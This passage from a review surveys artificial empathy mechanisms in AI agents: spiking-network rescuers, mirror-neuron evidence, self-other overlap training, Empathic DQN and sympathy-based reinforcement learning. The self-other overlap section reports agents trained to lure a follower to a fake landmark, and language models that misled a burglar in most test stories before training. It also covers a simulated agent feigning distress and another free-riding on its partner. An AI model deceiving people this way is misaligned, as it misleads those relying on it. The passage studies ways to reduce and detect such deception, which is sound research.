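*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which an agent loses points by rescuing another. Agent A earns 10 points for reaching its own goal and loses one point for every step. While A is on its way, agent B may get into danger and turn red. A can turn B green again by going to a second location, but this takes extra steps.

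Agent A again learns the link between colour and distress from its own experience. The connection from shared distress to reward is more elaborate than in the earlier model and imitates dopamine, a chemical that signals in the brain whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. When agent A's distress neurons fire, they inhibit its dopamine neurons. At each step, the model compares the firing rate of the dopamine neurons, S, with an expected rate, P:

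δ(t) = S(t) − P(t)

P(t+1) = P(t) + 0.2δ(t)

The empathic reward is 30δ(t), and the "moral reward" is the task reward plus the empathic reward:

R_moral = R_self-task + 30δ(t)

This total strengthens or weakens the connections between what agent A has just observed and what it has just done. Agent A's observations include a signal that is −1 while it shares agent B's distress and 0 otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues present the design as a duty never to remain indifferent to others in distress. In the equations, the factor of 30 gives weight to concern for others by making the empathic reward large enough to compete with the 10 points for the goal. They report that agent A starts to help when the empathic reward makes up more than 47.3 per cent of the total. With a task reward of 10, that threshold is an empathic reward of about 9.

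As a side effect of the equations, agent A also gets used to agent B's distress, and the immediate reward for ending it grows with the delay. Suppose the dopamine neurons fire at a rate of 0.9 when agent B is safe and 0.5 when it is in distress, and agent A has come to expect 0.9. Agent A receives −12 on the first step of distress, but only −1.6 on the tenth, because the expected rate has fallen close to 0.5. Rescuing agent B on the next step brings about +10.7, whereas a rescue straight after the first step would have brought only +2.4. An agent that adds up its rewards over a long period would gain nothing by waiting, because the earlier penalties offset the larger reward, but the learning rule in this model gives most of the credit to very recent actions.

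Zhao and colleagues varied the "empathy level" by adding inhibitory inputs to the distress neurons, and measured it by how strongly these neurons still fired. They trained agent A for 2,000 episodes at each level. After training, an agent at 95 per cent helped in every episode. At 70 per cent it helped in 5 to 9 out of every 10, at 45 per cent in 3 to 6, and at 10 per cent in none. Agents at intermediate levels helped mainly when the detour was short. Zhao and colleagues point out that people with more empathy also give more weight to others' interests. But the inhibition directly reduces the model's reward for helping, so the correlation follows from the design and isn't independent evidence that the model resembles people.

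A second experiment places three agents among ten snowdrifts. When any agent clears a drift, all three gain 6 points, and the one that did the work loses 4. An agent therefore gains 2 points by clearing a drift itself, but 6 if another agent clears it. Agents using the spiking model cleared an average of 0.29 drifts without empathy and 8.53 with full empathy. A standard reinforcement learner without empathy cleared 4.28, far more than the spiking model did without it. The two methods clearly differ in other ways, so the gap between 4.28 and 8.53 doesn't measure what empathy adds.

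When Zhao and colleagues paired agents of different levels, an agent at 75 per cent sometimes delayed clearing drifts. If its partner was at 50 per cent, it waited until the partner had cleared a drift and shown distress at doing so, then cleared one itself to relieve that distress. The reward for relief grows with delay, which may contribute to this behaviour, but the agent also clearly benefits from free-riding on its partner's work.

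### Rescue without shared pain

Another spiking model, built by some of the same researchers, rescues others but has no counterpart of pain. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for working out what others believe and intend. The researchers place a bystander and two pedestrians on a seven-by-seven grid. Walls block parts of the view, so a pedestrian may walk into a collision that the bystander can see coming.

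The bystander first works out what the pedestrian can see from where it stands, then classifies the pedestrian as reckless, experienced or cautious based on its recent movements. It uses both results to predict the pedestrian's next move, then judges whether that move is safe. The bystander does not need to have been hurt itself, and it reads movement instead of emotional expression.

The bystander helps because of a rule that its designers wrote. If it predicts that the pedestrian is safe, it continues towards its own goal. If it predicts danger, it follows a fixed policy of stopping the pedestrian. Its learned behaviour serves only its own progress, and each rescue takes 10 points off its score.

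In 100 random layouts for each type of pedestrian, the bystander reduced the risk to reckless and experienced pedestrians. It made almost no difference to cautious ones, which rarely needed help. The bystander's average score was 37.76 with a cautious pedestrian, 37.28 with an experienced one and 35.93 with a reckless one. If these gaps come from the 10-point penalty for each rescue, then compared with cautious pedestrians, the bystander made about 18 more rescues per 100 layouts with reckless pedestrians and about 5 more with experienced ones.

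The bystander shows that an agent can help without sharing another's distress. This fits Yoshida and Man's result that observing a partner's need was not enough, because the bystander also has a rule that makes it help, as coupling does in their agents. If helping requires giving up more and more reward, an agent that weighs a partner's relief against its own reward will stop at some point, as Zhao and colleagues' agents did at middling empathy levels. The bystander gives up 10 points whenever it predicts a collision and would give up 40, because its decision doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

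### What the mirror-neuron evidence supports

The structure of the spiking models is based on research on mirror neurons. According to *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a survey of publications from 1996 to 2024, researchers first recorded these cells in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys, a region that helps control movement. Those cells respond to actions, but the models need cells that respond to pain, and the evidence for these is more recent.

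Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from a brain region that in humans responds both to their own pain and to seeing another's. Each rat watched another rat receive electric shocks and, in separate sessions, felt a painful heat laser or heard a tone it had learned to fear. The researchers tracked 84 single neurons across all the sessions, and 59 of them responded when the other rat received a shock. Of these, 28 also responded to the laser and 14 to the tone, including 3 that responded to both.

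Carrillo and colleagues then trained a decoder on the neurons' firing while the rats watched others in pain, and it could also recover the intensity of a rat's own pain. Yoshida and Man's self-decoder transfers in the opposite direction, from self to other, but both decoders depend on self and other sharing a code. When the researchers temporarily shut down the region with a drug, rats froze less at the sight of another's shocks but as much as before at the feared tone. The region therefore helps cause the response to another's distress.

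The experiment also supports the idea of learning from one's own case. Carrillo and colleagues shocked the observers two to three weeks beforehand, because rats need this experience to react robustly to another's shocks. A self-decoder has a similar limitation. If a Possessor has always eaten well, it has few examples of what starvation looks like and has to extrapolate from milder hunger.

The rats' behaviour is an example of emotional contagion. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a review, argues against the simpler explanation that observers copy what they see. Observers freeze more when the other rat freezes more, but not at the same moments, and they don't copy the jumps it makes when shocked. Because freezing is not a form of helping, these results support the spiking models' account of perception but not of rescue.

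Carrillo and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons might have responded to pain and others to fear because the stimuli differed in how arousing or noticeable they were. The evidence in humans is weaker. Brain scans have not consistently shown a response specific to pain or a code shared between one's own pain and another's, possibly because each point in a scan combines the activity of millions of neurons.

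Much of the criticism of mirror neurons concerns broader claims about how people understand actions and speech. According to the review *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, brain areas with mirror neurons help distinguish details of an observed action, such as the type of grip, but don't help infer the person's intention. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* objects that many studies treat the firing of these cells as a sign that a monkey has understood an action, instead of measuring understanding separately. It also disputes applying the findings in monkeys to people. The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok criticized the theory that people understand speech by mirroring it. Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024) describes the years of hype, the backlash that followed, and the decline in research on these cells.

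Critics and defenders also disagree about where mirror neurons come from. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that they form after birth, when someone repeatedly does an action while seeing it. BrainFacts' *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research* gives the examples of dancing in time with others and being imitated by a parent. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers still debate whether genetic predispositions guide this learning. Feng and colleagues' timing rule works much as Heyes proposes, so their model doesn't depend on mirror neurons being an inborn adaptation for empathy. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2010), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, argue that mirror neurons could develop through association and still contribute to inferences about what others are doing.

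### What if the other agent looks different?

An agent that learns to read expressions from its own states assumes that the same expression means the same thing in another agent. Yoshida and Man justify this assumption by comparing their agents to animals of the same species, whose emotional expressions arise from similar mechanisms. In their simulations, the mechanisms are identical because both agents use the same encoder.

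Even a small difference in how strongly agents express themselves could have a large effect. If a Partner's expressions are half as strong as the Possessor's, the decoder returns −0.2 when the Partner's energy is −0.4, and the Possessor estimates a drive of 0.04 instead of 0.16. Because the drive is the square of the energy value, the Partner receives only a quarter of the weight the designer intended (0.125 instead of w = 0.5) and would get less help than a more expressive partner with the same need.

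Agents may also have different needs. The Possessor calculates the Partner's drive using its own set point, an energy of 0, so it would try to keep the Partner at 0 even if the Partner thrived at 0.5. In the colour-based models, an agent that turned blue when injured would activate none of the rescuer's pain neurons, and a healthy agent that was red would activate them all the time.

Nobody has tested such differences in the models described here. Yoshida and Man never vary the encoder, and in the models of Feng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, the colours mean the same thing for every agent. Zhao and colleagues also transferred their model to two small humanoid Nao robots. The first robot learned to associate the forced bending of its arm with pain, and when a person bent the second robot's arm, the first called out "Stop it!" But the robots had the same kind of body, and the researchers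 fed the second robot's joint signals directly into the first robot's perception neurons, so the first did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

An agent could instead treat its own case as a first guess and correct it by observation. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, applied a similar idea to goals rather than feelings. They trained an agent to collect food on a grid, then used its networks as the starting point for a model of another agent, which was heading for the lower-left edge. Training adjusted the model to fit the other agent's observed movements but penalised it for straying far from the first agent's networks. A decoy that moved at random made the task harder.

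Over five runs, the resulting system learned to imitate the edge-seeking agent and performed almost as well as that agent. One agent's experience can therefore help to model another with a different goal. However, the two agents had the same architecture, and Kuhn and colleagues state that it "remains untested" how performance declines as agents diverge. In Yoshida and Man's system, by contrast, nothing the Partner does can improve the decoder if the Partner's expressions differ from the Possessor's.

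### Noisy and false expressions

Random noise would probably distort the reward less than a consistent difference between agents would. Suppose the decoder returns the Partner's true energy s plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The estimated drive then averages s² + σ² instead of s², so the Partner seems needier than it is. But the reward depends on the change in drive from one step to the next, so σ² cancels out on average. The noise would slow learning by making individual rewards less reliable, but the same actions would still be rewarded on average.

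Noise would disrupt the timing of help more, because a Possessor that relies on a single misleading expression may feed the Partner at the wrong moment. If the Possessor's own expressions are also noisy during training, the decoder learns to guess values close to the Possessor's average energy, since these keep the squared error low. It would then underestimate hunger when hunger is extreme and help matters most.

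None of these experiments adds noise to the expressions. The closest test, by Zhao and colleagues, restricted what agents could see in the snowdrift game, which hid some expressions entirely but didn't make the visible ones less clear. With full empathy, three agents cleared 8.53 drifts when they could see the whole eight-by-eight grid, 8.22 when each saw a five-by-five area, and 6.79 when each saw a three-by-three area. At 50 per cent empathy, they cleared more with the five-by-five view (6.00) than with the full one (4.60). Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents rely less on others to do the work when they can't watch them.

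Zhao and colleagues tested false expressions by making agent B feign distress half of the time when it was safe. They gave agent A an empathy level of 95 per cent. In 10 trials of up to 100 steps, agent A made 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones. It reached its own goal in only 4 trials, and its average penalty was 60.9 points, compared with 12 when agent B did not feign distress.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues had agent A check agent B's surroundings against its own experience of what causes distress. If agent B turned red with no danger nearby, agent A ignored it. The pointless rescues stopped, agent A reached its goal in all 10 trials, and the points it lost fell to 10.8. Real rescues also fell, from 124 to 12, probably in large part because trials were shorter, since a trial ends when agent A reaches its own goal. The published counts do not include cases in which agent A ignored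 real distress, so it is unclear whether the defence made it too suspicious.

Zhao and colleagues concede that this deception was crude and that a more sophisticated deceiver would be harder to counter. The defence also depends on the observer being able to see what causes the distress. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, a Partner goes hungry because time passes, and its surroundings look the same whether it is starving or full. Their Partner cannot lie, because its energy determines its expression. If it could choose its expression, a Possessor that relied on the self-decoder could not check whether the Partner's hunger was real.

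## Does representing oneself and others alike change behaviour?

The designers of the spiking models in the previous section built in some of the link between an agent's own pain and the sight of another's. A neural network may also learn to process its own situation and another's in similar ways without anyone planning it, because reusing the same units is an efficient way to do its task. Researchers can also train a network to treat the two more alike. This section is about whether such similarity changes how the agent behaves towards others.

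To measure how similarly an agent represents itself and others, researchers record the activations of the network's hidden units, which lie between its input and its output, once when the agent is in some situation and once when another agent is. They can then check whether the same units are more active in both cases than when neither agent is in that situation. They can also calculate the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the two sets of activations. A lower error means more overlap. For example, if two units have activations of 0.8 and 0.1 in the first case and 0.6 and 0.3 in the second, the error is (0.04 + 0.04)/2 = 0.04.

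Representing oneself and others alike does not necessarily make an agent helpful. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent uses its own policy to predict another agent's moves and infer that agent's hidden goal. This improved performance in adversarial tasks as well as cooperative ones, because knowing what it would do in a rival's place also helps an agent win.

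### Frog and Toad

In a master's thesis, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for mirror-like units that arise without being built in. The thesis uses a game in which two players, Frog and Toad, move along a strip of 32 cells. Hopping over rough ground drains a player's energy, and a player with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or its partner helps. Helping takes one unit of energy from the helper and gives the partner two. The strip scrolls forward only if both players keep moving, so a stranded partner soon holds up the other player.

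A selfish player therefore has a reason to help. Wyrick originally hypothesised that mirror-like units become more likely the more each agent depends on the other. But the rules set the same degree of dependence for every network, so the experiment cannot show whether dependence matters.

The networks also learned from labelled examples rather than from reward. Wyrick generated about six million game states by random play, and a hand-written function labelled each one with Frog's approximate best move: hop, jump for a fly, leap or help. The networks help because they were trained to reproduce these labels, and how they represent Toad's distress when they help is still unknown.

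### The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index

Wyrick compares each unit's average activation when neither player is in distress with its average when only Frog is, and when only Toad is. The unit's mirror score is the smaller of the two increases:

score = min(Δ_Frog, Δ_Toad)

A unit that responds to only one player's distress therefore scores close to zero or below. The Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index is the average score of the units in a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. The table shows four of the 17 units in the first hidden layer of one network, which agreed with the labels on 92.1 per cent of 100,000 test states.

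| Unit | Neither in distress | Only Frog | Only Toad | Both | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0483 | 0.0399 | 0.1007 | 0.0352 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0543 | 0.0393 | 0.1293 | 0.0366 |
| 9 | 0.0203 | 0.0128 | 0.0742 | 0.0112 | −0.0075 |
| 11 | 0.0300 | 0.0345 | 0.0956 | 0.0363 | 0.0045 |

Units 3 and 7 are mirror-like, as are units 12 and 13, while units 9 and 11 respond mainly to Toad's distress.

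The index evidently averages over the network's four output units, one for each move, as well as its hidden units, because dividing Wyrick's total scores by the corresponding index values gives the number of hidden units plus four. If the network is more likely to choose a particular move when either player is in distress, the index can rise even if no hidden unit is mirror-like.

A simpler explanation than a shared concept of distress is that the mirror-like units could also be adding up their inputs. The input codes a hopping Frog as 4, a hopping Toad as 5, and either player in distress as 9. The sum is therefore 9 when neither player is in distress, 13 when only Toad is, 14 when only Frog is and 18 when both are. All four mirror-like units follow this order. Wyrick regards the shared code for distress as useful because, when both players are in distress, the input does not show which is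 which, and the network has to choose a move without information about its own position. But the same code could make a unit look mirror-like even if it represented nothing about self or other. Giving each player's distress a different number would test this.

Wyrick trained 50 configurations and examined more than 3,500 checkpoints. The examples with the highest index had one or two hidden layers of 9 to 15 units, and most of those with the lowest had three layers. Wyrick attributes this to "neural economy", meaning that a smaller network has to reuse its units because it lacks the capacity to memorise separate cases. However, the low-index examples had also learned the game less well, with a validation loss of about 0.08 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. In the training run that Wyrick plots, the index peaked early, soon after the network became competent, and then fell as the network kept improving.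 Mirror-like responses may be a stage in learning the game rather than a requirement for playing it well.

### Do the mirror-like units cause helping?

Wyrick traced the strongest positive connections from the mirror-like units through the second hidden layer to the four moves. All four mirror-like units feed a unit that strongly favours leaping, which carries Frog five spaces forward for one unit of energy. Wyrick calls this a self-preservation circuit because leaping avoids rough ground, and suggests that the network protects itself when it confuses its own distress with Toad's. This interpretation is uncertain, since a Frog that has run out of energy cannot leap.

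Two other units in the second layer favour helping. One receives positive input only from units 9 and 11, so it responds to Toad's distress without using the mirror-like units. Wyrick calls this the tactical help circuit. The other also receives input from three of the mirror-like units, and Wyrick describes this "empathy-influenced" circuit as a functional basis for affective empathy.

The mirror-like units supply about a quarter of the increase in positive input to this second help circuit when Toad gets into distress. This is a rough estimate from the published figures, found by multiplying the connection strength of each of the five positive inputs by its rise in activation. Units 9 and 11 supply the rest of the increase, so the network's helping seems to depend more on telling Toad from Frog than on treating them alike.

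This evidence is correlational. Wyrick reports activations and connection strengths, but no experiment that switches off the mirror-like units to measure how often the network still helps. Because the tactical circuit doesn't use those units, at least some helping might continue without them.

Other researchers have intervened in this way, but on different kinds of units. *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial agents' networks developed shared patterns of activity as the agents learned to interact. When the researchers disrupted the components behind these patterns, the agents performed far fewer social actions. This is causal evidence, but it concerns similarity between two agents' networks, not between self and other within one network.

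In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents that earned a reward only if they coordinated their actions within a time window. The agents' networks came to represent information about the partner, and some units encoded the decisions to "hold" or "proceed". Disrupting those units impaired cooperation. Because both agents gained from success, the task doesn't test whether an agent would give anything up for its partner.

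### Training an agent to represent self and other alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, directly increase the similarity between a model's representations of itself and of others, then observe how its behaviour changes. They cite studies in which extreme altruists' brains responded more similarly than usual to their own distress and to others', while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap. These comparisons cannot show that overlap causes altruism. Changing the overlap experimentally comes closer to testing cause and effect, although the researchers measured deception rather than altruism.

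In the reinforcement-learning test, a blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal and which is a fake. A red agent doesn't know, so it follows the blue agent and gets trapped if it reaches the fake. The researchers trained a deceptive baseline by rewarding the blue agent when the red agent was close to the fake landmark. The blue agent learned to lure the red agent there before going to the goal. An honest baseline, rewarded only for approaching the goal, went straight to it.

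The researchers then continued to train the deceptive agent for 10,000 episodes. They kept the reward for deception but added a further loss:

loss = MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

Here MSE is the mean squared error. A_self contains the hidden activations when the red agent is out of the blue agent's view. The researchers obtain A_other by editing the same observation so that the red agent is in view and running the network again. The second term penalises the agent when its velocity, v, differs from that of the original deceptive agent given the same observation. This term is meant to preserve the agent's abilities while the first term changes its representations.

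The researchers counted a move as deceptive if it went towards the fake landmark while the red agent was in view and the two landmarks lay in clearly different directions. They repeated the count with a range of thresholds. Over eight random seeds, the retrained agent behaved more like the honest baseline than the deceptive one, even though deception still earned it reward.

This result may have little to do with empathy. "Self" here means that the red agent is out of sight and "other" means that it is in sight, so bringing the two sets of activations together teaches the blue agent to react less to the red agent's presence. An agent that behaves as if it were alone will not lure others into a trap, but it also won't respond when another agent needs help.

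The same explanation may account for the paper's finding that average overlap distinguished the honest from the deceptive baseline with 94 per cent accuracy when measured over 100 to 500 episodes per seed, and with 100 per cent accuracy over longer samples. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that overlap could help to identify deceptive agents. But the deceptive agent has to keep track of its follower, whereas the honest one can ignore it. An agent rewarded for rescuing its follower would also have to keep track of it, so it might get the same low overlap score as the deceptive agent.

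### The burglar test

The researchers also applied the method to three language models. In the test story, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object. One room contains that object and another contains a cheap one, but only the model knows which is which. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model recommends the room with the cheap one.

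The researchers wrote pairs of training prompts that differed only in whom they referred to. In one prompt, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Training reduced the mean squared error between the activations for the two prompts at one layer. The researchers then tested each model on 250 versions of the story with new objects and rooms, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

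| Model | Before training | Instructed to be honest | After overlap training | After training: treasure hunt | After training: escape room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 ± 1.9 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 ± 7.1 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 ± 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The treasure hunt and the escape room are new stories in which the model can again mislead Bob about where something is. Before training, all three models misled him at least 98.8 per cent of the time. After training, the two larger models' honesty carried over to both stories, but Mistral still deceived Bob in almost every treasure hunt. The training had little effect on general ability. On MT-Bench, a test of how well models answer varied questions, Gemma's score fell from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys's from 8.96 to 8.5, while Mistral's stayed about the same.

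The effect is large, but its cause is less certain. For Gemma, the researchers' first measure of overlap, taken across one type of layer, was 0.527 both before and after training. They then measured another type of layer, where the difference had fallen from 11 to 7.67. They compared the trained models only with untrained models and with an instruction to be honest. They did not test ordinary training on honest answers, or training that brings together prompts about two people other than the model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement depends on pairing self with other. The baseline also varies between versions of the work. The workshop abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent for Mistral.

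The models' explanations do not suggest concern for Bob. In one published example, the trained Mistral model directs him to the dining room, where the espresso machine is, but adds that the plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others. It probably names the right room because it now answers Bob's question as it would answer its own, and someone looking for an espresso machine has no reason to send themselves to the wrong room.

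### Keeping track of who is who

Critics of overlap training object that an agent has to distinguish itself from others to act at all. If someone asks a household robot for a sandwich, the robot should not conclude that it wants one itself. Helping also requires this distinction because others have different needs, as did the friend in the first section who wanted green beans instead of chocolate.

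Carauleanu and colleagues reply that their method reduces unnecessary distinctions and keeps useful ones. In the reinforcement-learning test, the velocity term is supposed to protect the useful ones. They used no such term for the language models, but they adjusted activations at only one layer and used task-specific prompts. They expect to add a similar term for language models in larger experiments.

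They also tested whether the trained models could still tell themselves from Bob. In a story called "Perspectives", the model finds an object in one room and Bob finds the same kind of object in another. A game-show host then asks where Bob thinks the object is. Mistral and Gemma still answered correctly every time after training, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95.2 per cent. Training had therefore not completely removed the models' distinction between themselves and Bob. However, the story does not test whether a model respects Bob's preferences when they differ from its own, and its question about Bob's belief is easy because the text mentions the room where he saw the object.

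The researchers suggest that future training could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, though they warn that this would need careful balancing. A helpful agent needs to give another's preferences weight in its decisions, but its own preferences don't have to be similar. Yoshida and Man's coupled drive separates the weight, w, from the estimate of the Partner's hunger. A loss that pulls whole sets of activations together cannot separate the weight given to preferences from the preferences themselves as cleanly.

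The burglar test cannot show whether overlap training makes a model more helpful, because Bob and the model both want the espresso machine. Telling Bob the truth gives him what he wants and frustrates the goal the story assigns to the model, so it looks like help if judged only by outcome. But a model that confused Bob with itself would give the same answer as one that cared about him. If Bob wanted the plastic fork instead, a caring model would send him to the bedroom, while a confused one would still send him to the espresso machine.

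## What does an agent learn by imagining itself in another's place?

Some reinforcement-learning agents are designed to estimate how good another agent's position would be for themselves, because they cannot see the other agent's reward. They then factor this estimate into their own decisions. The estimate is sound as long as both agents are rewarded for the same things. Later designs try to learn what the other agent is rewarded for, or to work without this information. In most of these experiments, one agent learns while the other follows a fixed rule.

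### Swapping positions

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took loose inspiration from the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated. They extended the deep Q-network, or DQN, a standard learning method. A DQN is a neural network, Q(s, a), that estimates the value of taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step, training moves the estimate towards a target:

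y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the best action available there.

Empathic DQN adds a second network, Q_emp, which chooses the actions. To train it, the program constructs an imaginary state, s_emp, by taking the next state and exchanging the positions of the two agents. The first network then estimates what this swapped state would be worth to the learner itself. The target for the second network mixes the two values:

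y_emp = βy + (1 − β)γ max Q(s_emp, a′)

The number β sets how selfish the agent is and is unrelated to the scaling constant β in Yoshida and Man's reward. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it considers only the prospects it imagines for the other. The second half of the formula contains no immediate reward because the learner can't see what reward the other has just received.

Suppose a robot shares a room with a cat. When they collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The robot earns 1 point per step and can move to the cell just above the cat or step away. The values in this table are invented, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

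| | Move above the cat | Step away |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own value in the next state | 9 | 8 |
| Value of the swapped state | 3 | 7 |
| Selfish target, y | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |
| Empathic target, y_emp | 0.5 × 9.1 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.9 | 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.45 × 7 = 7.25 |

The robot's prospects are best above the cat, because from there it can eliminate the only danger in the room. After the swap, the robot is below the cat, where it has learned that it gets hurt. A selfish robot therefore attacks, while the empathic one steps away. If the attack's Q_emp value had been 6.5, this update would lower it towards 5.9. With these values, the robot spares the cat at any β below 0.8.

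### A cat to avoid and batteries to share

Bussmann and colleagues tested this design in such a room. The cat wandered at random, and the robot saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it. The robot earned 1 point per step for up to 500 steps, but the episode ended early if the cat harmed it. If the robot harmed the cat, the cat disappeared. The researchers compared several values of β with a plain DQN and with a DQN that lost 100 points for harming the cat. They trained each version five times.

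Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly, because the cat stayed in the room and remained dangerous. With enough training, they learned to survive without harming it. The 100-point penalty also reduced harm, but a designer has to foresee a particular harm to write a penalty for it. Empathic DQN doesn't require that foresight, although somebody still has to program the swap. A robot that spares the cat gives up some safety for the cat's benefit, but it is only refraining from doing damage, which is not quite help.

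The swap probably makes the cat look safer than it is. The robot learned around a cat that wanders at random, so when it imagines itself in the cat's place, it treats the other agent as a random wanderer, even though the real robot may be heading straight for the cat. The formula also takes the best action available in the cat's position, which for a trained robot would be to dodge, but the cat moves at random.

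In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human shared a room with nine batteries. Each agent earned 1.0 for the first battery it collected, 0.9 for its second, 0.8 for its third and so on. A robot that took all nine would earn 5.4 and leave the human nothing. If the robot took five and the human four, they would earn 4.0 and 3.4, a total 2 points higher. Bussmann and colleagues measured fairness as twice the smaller reward divided by the sum of both rewards, so 1 means an equal split. A split of seven batteries to two scores 0.56, and five to four scores 0.92.

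As β fell, the robot collected fewer batteries. At β = 1 it hoarded them, at 0.5 the division was fairest, and at 0.25 the robot ended up with less than the human. The swap suits this task because the human's batteries lose value on the same schedule as the robot's, and the robot can see how many each has. When it imagines itself as a human with one battery, it correctly values the next one at 0.9.

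In both experiments, the swap required information that the robot did not have. To imagine itself in the cat's place, the robot needs the five-by-five view around the cat. If the cat is in a corner of the robot's own view, the robot cannot see 16 of those 25 cells. The simulator filled them in, even when the cat was out of sight. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this requires omniscience. They suggest that a robot could instead recognise other agents with an object detector and use a learned model of the world to predict what it would see from their positions.

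### A thirsty cat at a wall socket

Bussmann and colleagues also point out that a robot, unlike a cat, may earn reward by plugging itself into a wall. A robot that projects its own values onto a cat can therefore misjudge what the cat needs. Suppose the robot can nudge a thirsty cat towards a wall socket or a water bowl. Neither nudge brings the robot any immediate reward, and either leaves it in a state worth 5. From its own experience, the robot values a place beside the socket at 8 and a place beside the bowl at 1. With γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the target is 2.25 + 3.6 = 5.85 for the socket and 2.25 + 0.45 = 2.7 for the bowl, so the robot nudges the cat towards the socket.

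Making the robot less selfish makes the mistake worse. At β = 0, the socket's lead over the bowl grows from 3.15 to 6.3. The cat can't correct the robot by walking back to the bowl every time, because the robot learns Q only from its own rewards. The reward models that Mohamed and colleagues use with many learners have the same limitation.

Some experiences transfer better than others. A fall hurts most bodies, whereas people disagree about which foods are delicious. Bussmann and colleagues therefore suggest a "silver rule", under which the agent projects only its negative rewards. The robot would then have no reason to push the cat to the socket, but it would also have no reason to bring the cat to the water unless it learned what the cat wants.

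### Inferring wants from behaviour

In an early attempt at this, Potapov and Rodionov (2013, *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*) put two learning agents in small simulated environments where the next state depended on both agents' actions. The first agent could not observe the second agent's actions or rewards. For a while, it always took the same action in a given state and counted how often that state came back. It then tried another action and compared the counts. A high count suggests that the second agent likes what the first one does in that state, because it should then steer the world back there.

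The first agent used these frequencies as estimates of the second agent's values and maximised its own reward plus the estimate. The second agent earned almost as much as when the first could see its rewards directly, but the first earned less than when it acted selfishly. The method has weaknesses. A state may recur often only because the environment tends to lead there. The first agent also has to keep repeating actions that the second may dislike, and the second needs enough control over the environment to reveal its preferences.

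Inverse reinforcement learning is a more general approach. It starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first train a network to predict which action the other agent will take in each state. They treat the network's outputs as the other's action values, Q_other, and rearrange the DQN target to recover a reward:

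r_other = Q_other(s, a) − γ max Q_other(s′, a′)

The program expresses this reward as a set of weights on events, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It rescales the weights so that their total size equals that of the learner's own, then trains the learner on a mixture:

R_sympathetic = βR_own + (1 − β)R_other

Unlike in Empathic DQN, β changes with the situation. Let V_other and V_own be the best values that the two agents can expect after the learner's action. The program calculates

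ρ = (V_other − V_own) / (largest gap between them in any state the learner could have reached)

β = sigmoid(cρ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. The constant c sets how sharply β responds. If an action leaves the other agent much better off than the learner, β rises and the learner becomes more selfish. This is meant to stop an agent from letting a predator eat it just because the predator would benefit.

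The researchers tried this in the video game Pacman, with Pacman as the learner. It earned 10 points per pellet and 100 for eating them all, and lost 500 if the ghost caught it. After eating a power pellet, it could earn 50 more by harming the ghost. With c = 1, a sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that its strategy was easier to learn, because it could avoid the ghost at all times. On the smallest board, β averaged 0.27 for actions that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for actions that got Pacman killed.

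The second figure, 0.86, is puzzling because the formula keeps β between 0.27 and 0.73 at c = 1 if ρ stays between −1 and 1, as Senadeera and colleagues intend. The higher value suggests that the program's learned model wrongly predicted which states Pacman could have reached.

The formula also depends more on which agent scores higher than on how much the learner gives up. If every available action leaves the other agent with 51 points and the learner with 50, ρ is 1 and β, the other agent's weight, is 0.73. If the scores are reversed, β drops to 0.27, so a one-point change for each agent changes the weight by a factor of nearly three.

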